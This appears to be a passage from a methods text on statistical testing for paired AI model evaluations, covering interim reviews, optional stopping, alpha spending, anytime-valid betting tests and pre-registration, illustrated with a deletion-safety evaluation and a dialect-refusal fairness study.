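The review doesn't raise the false-alarm rate. It changes the final number of discordant pairs, but the decision depends only on how many there have been so far, not on which arm won them. The final split therefore follows the same binomial distribution as in a fixed design with that many discordant pairs. Schepers and colleagues prove this, and their simulations measure only power and sample size.

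Each scenario had 10,000 simulated trials, with a true gap of 15 points and a discordance rate of 20%. A planner who knew that rate would need 72 pairs.

| Pairs at the review | Average total after the review | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 95.7 | 83.0% |
| 30 | 84.8 | 85.1% |
| 45 | 80.1 | 84.8% |
| 60 | 79.1 | 85.5% |

Power was above the 80% target each time, but this took 10% to 33% more pairs than the ideal design. An early review adds the most pairs because a count from 15 pairs is so noisy that it often leads to a needlessly large second stage.

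Schepers and colleagues also varied the discordance rate from 17.5% to 30% and found that power stayed at about 84%. In that series, however, they kept the share of discordant pairs favouring one side at 87.5%, so the gap grew from 13 to 22.5 points along with the rate. The harder case for a safety evaluation is a fixed gap with more disagreement than expected. Another series tested this with a gap of 15 points, using 25 complete pairs at the review and early readings from 13 more. As the rate rose from 17.5% to 30%, power fell only from 84.6% to 81.3%, because the review led to a much larger second stage.

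The company would have to add a minimum size for the second stage. If the true discordance rate is 18%, a pilot of 20 prompts has a 27% chance of producing two or fewer discordant pairs. The estimated rate is then below the 12-point gap, so A's share of the discordant pairs in step 2 comes out above 100%. With 60 prompts at the review, the chance of an estimate below 12% falls to 13%.

A results page with each arm's pass rate can accidentally break the blinding by showing which arm is ahead, so the company should use a script that prints only the number of discordant pairs. The first batch counts towards the final test only if nobody changes the prompts or the grading after seeing it. The proof covers only one comparison. With four interfaces, prompts that A wins in the agent may also be more likely to give discordant results in the chat application, so the discordant count from one interface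 can hint at the direction in another. An evaluator who tests several interfaces is safer planning for a high discordance rate from the start.

### Adding prompts until the result is significant

The company's first evaluation ended at 9 to 2, with a p-value of 0.065. At 18% discordance, running between five and six more prompts would produce one more discordant pair on average. If that pair favours A, the split becomes 10 to 2 and the p-value falls to 0.039. Even if the two models are equally careful, the next discordant pair has an even chance of producing this "significant" result.

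The same problem affects an evaluator who tests after every discordant pair and stops at the first p-value below 0.05. With two equal arms, this can happen for the first time at only three points up to the twelfth pair:

- **Pair 6.** The first six pairs all favour the same arm. This happens in 2 of 64 sequences, or 0.0313.
- **Pair 9.** The split is 8 to 1, and the evaluator hasn't already stopped. The one exception must therefore be among the first six pairs. Six positions and two directions make 12 of 512 sequences, or 0.0234.
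- **Pair 12.** The split is 10 to 2. Both exceptions must be among the first nine pairs, or the evaluator would have stopped at the ninth, and at least one must be among the first six. Nine positions give 36 ways to place two exceptions. Three of these put both in positions 7 to 9, which leaves 33. With two directions, that makes 66 of 4,096 sequences, or 0.0161.

A significant split at any other count, such as 9 to 1 at the tenth pair, can occur only after the evaluator has stopped. The three probabilities add up to a false-alarm rate of 0.071, compared with 0.039 for a single test at the twelfth pair.

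The false-positive rate keeps growing with repeated testing, reaching 0.107 by the twentieth pair, compared with 0.041 for a single test at that point. An evaluator who kept adding prompts and testing without limit would eventually reject every true null hypothesis.

*Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), which tests how well models read financial charts, notes that people routinely stop API evaluations early because of budgets, withdrawn models or interim results. Only the last of these reasons invalidates the ordinary test. The other two don't depend on which arm is winning, so the test remains valid on whatever data exist.

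The company should therefore report 0.065 as the outcome of its first evaluation and test the new scenarios of its second one alone.

### A fixed number of planned looks

Evaluators sometimes have good reason to look at the results early, for example because the candidate may be so much worse that finishing the run would waste money. They can then plan the looks and divide the 5% error rate among them, a method called **alpha spending**. Most plans allot very little to the early looks, which leaves the final cut-off close to 0.05.

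Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, used this approach to search for factors that sway a model's decisions but don't appear in its stated reasoning. They gave seven models job, loan and university applications in two versions that differed in one feature, such as the applicant's gender, and applied McNemar's test to the pairs of decisions. The two decisions differed in 5% to 20% of pairs. Each search began with 20 applications from each of ten groups and grew over four to six stages to up to 2,500 applications.

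At each stage, they compared the p-value with a threshold of

2 × [1 − Φ(z / √t)]

where t is the share of the available applications used so far, Φ is the area under the normal curve below a given point, and z is the usual cut-off on that curve, 1.96 for a 5% test. The second column of the table gives this threshold for four evenly spaced looks. The third gives the standard cut-offs for the same looks from O'Brien and Fleming's 1979 method, on which the formula is based.

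| Share of prompts used | Threshold from the formula | O'Brien–Fleming cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.00009 | 0.00005 |
| 50% | 0.0056 | 0.0042 |
| 75% | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| 100% | 0.050 | 0.043 |

The formula's values are slightly too lenient as cut-offs, because in alpha spending they are the total error allowed up to each look, including what earlier looks already used. With four or five evenly spaced looks, comparing p-values directly with the formula gives a false-alarm rate of about 6% instead of 5%. The excess was probably small in the study by Arcuschin and colleagues, because they tested 30 to 190 features per model and corrected for that, which lowered the final cut-off to between 0.0003 and 0.0016. It would be larger for a single comparison at 0.05.

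Once a feature had at least 25 discordant pairs, they also stopped testing it if its simulated chance of ever reaching significance was below 1%. Stopping early for this reason can't create a false alarm, so the rule uses none of the 5%. Together, the two rules cut the number of pairs tested per feature by about 40% and the total cost by about a third, from an estimated $7,500 to $5,000.

An O'Brien–Fleming plan with four looks needs only 2% to 3% more prompts than a single test with the same power, but a small evaluation gains little from planned looks. Suppose the company plans 102 prompts and looks once before the end, at 51, with cut-offs of 0.005 at the first look and 0.048 at the end. If the first look finds nine discordant pairs, about the expected number, all nine would have to favour the same arm for the company to stop. If the real gap is 12 points, the company has about an 11%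 chance of stopping there, which saves an average of six prompts. It would also be unlikely to reach the 25 discordant pairs that Arcuschin and colleagues required before giving up, because 102 prompts produce about 18.

A result that stops the evaluation early also tends to overstate the gap, for the same reason that significant results from small samples do. When the company reports the gap, it should also say that the run stopped early.

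### Tests that are valid at any stopping time

Planned looks don't suit an evaluation without a planned end, such as a leaderboard that adds models every week. Such evaluations can use **anytime-valid tests**, which keep the false-alarm rate below 5% even if the evaluator checks after every prompt and stops whenever the result looks good.

The test works like a betting game in which a gambler starts with one unit of money and bets on which arm will win each discordant pair. If the arms are equal, no betting strategy makes money on average, and by Ville's inequality the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20. An evaluator who rejects the null hypothesis when the total reaches 20 therefore has a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, however often they check.

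Kotawala spreads the opening stake evenly over 98 possible values of A's share of the discordant pairs, from 1% to 99% without 50%. After b wins for A and c wins for B, the gambler holds the average over those values of

share^b × (1 − share)^c × 2^(b+c)

The company's 9-to-2 split would give 3.2 units, far short of 20. The next table shows the least lopsided split that leads to rejection under each rule.

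| Discordant pairs | One planned exact test | Anytime-valid test |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6–0 | none |
| 8 | 8–0 | 8–0 |
| 12 | 10–2 | 11–1 |
| 20 | 15–5 | 17–3 |

Kotawala calculates that the stricter rule requires 2.15 times as many questions at the size of MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032. In simulations based on two pairs of models from another benchmark, the test took 1.84 to 2.32 times as many questions on average as the fixed design, with false-alarm rates of 3.5% and 4.3%. If the factor of 2.15 held for smaller samples, the company would need about 220 prompts instead of 102.

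Under this standard, five of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in the MMLU-Pro top ten are unresolved, compared with four for a single test. The additional one is the 1.88-point gap between Reflection-70B and Arcee-Blitz, which requires about 12,400 questions for 80% power. Kotawala writes that the existing data for this pair do not cross the anytime-valid threshold. That appears to be a mistake, because the published split of 1,680 to 1,454 gives about 79 units in the formula above. The benchmark is slightly too small to give 80% power for a gap of that size, but the observed result is significant even under continuous checking.

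The bets also have to be on independent results. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* groups related items into blocks and places one bet per block. The company would likewise have to bet once per scenario, not once per response.

Researchers who favour these methods stress the data they save. According to *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026), the savings often outweigh the extra computation that repeated tests require. Savings are most likely when the real gap is much larger than the evaluator planned for, because the test can then stop long before it reaches the planned number of prompts. For the company, which can write all its prompts in advance and wait for the results, a single planned test takes fewer resources.

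### What to fix in writing before the run

Every method above requires the evaluator to make certain decisions before seeing which arm leads. Outsiders can check the timing only if the evaluator records those decisions in a dated document. The table lists the decisions, each with an example entry from the company's second evaluation.

| Item | The company's entry |
|---|---|
| Prompts | 240 new scenarios, saved before the first run, with any rewordings of one scenario marked as a group |
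| Interface variants | plain API, system prompt, chat application and agent, with the model version and settings for each |
| Number of runs | one per prompt, variant and arm |
| Scoring rule | a pass if the model asks before deleting; a fail if it deletes without asking or does neither; graders don't know which model they are reading |
| Test | the exact test in each variant, with Holm's procedure across the four |
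| Sidedness | two-sided |
| Smallest effect of interest | 12 points in any variant |
| Stopping rule | stop after all 240 prompts; nobody compares the arms before then |

The figure of 240 prompts comes from the other entries. With the cut-off corrected for four interfaces, Connor's formula gives 230 prompts for a 12-point gap at 30% discordance, and the other ten allow for the exact test. At 18% discordance, the formula would give only 137, so the company is using about 100 extra prompts in case its guess about discordance is wrong.

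The plan for the Iraqi fairness evaluation covers most of these items and several that are easy to forget. Alseelawi and Aljumaily will send each request three times and count it as refused if the model refuses at least twice. They use a one-sided test for whether models refuse requests in Iraqi dialect more often than the same requests in standard Arabic, because their earlier work found refusals triggered by dialect. They chose a two-sided test for differences between communities, where they had no such reason to predict a direction. They also specify how they will handle empty or cut-off replies and which tests belong to each family for Holm's procedure.

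Every model will go through the whole set twice, and a hypothesis will count as supported only if the corrected test rejects the null both times. This reduces power somewhat, but it guards against results that depend on one lucky run. It does not guard against an unrepresentative set of requests.

Plans sometimes have to change because a provider withdraws a model or a scenario turns out to be broken. Alseelawi and Aljumaily will publish each departure from the plan with its date, reason and effect on the results. Kotawala recommends releasing the pass or fail mark for every prompt, so that anyone can rerun the planned test and see how the changes affected the results.
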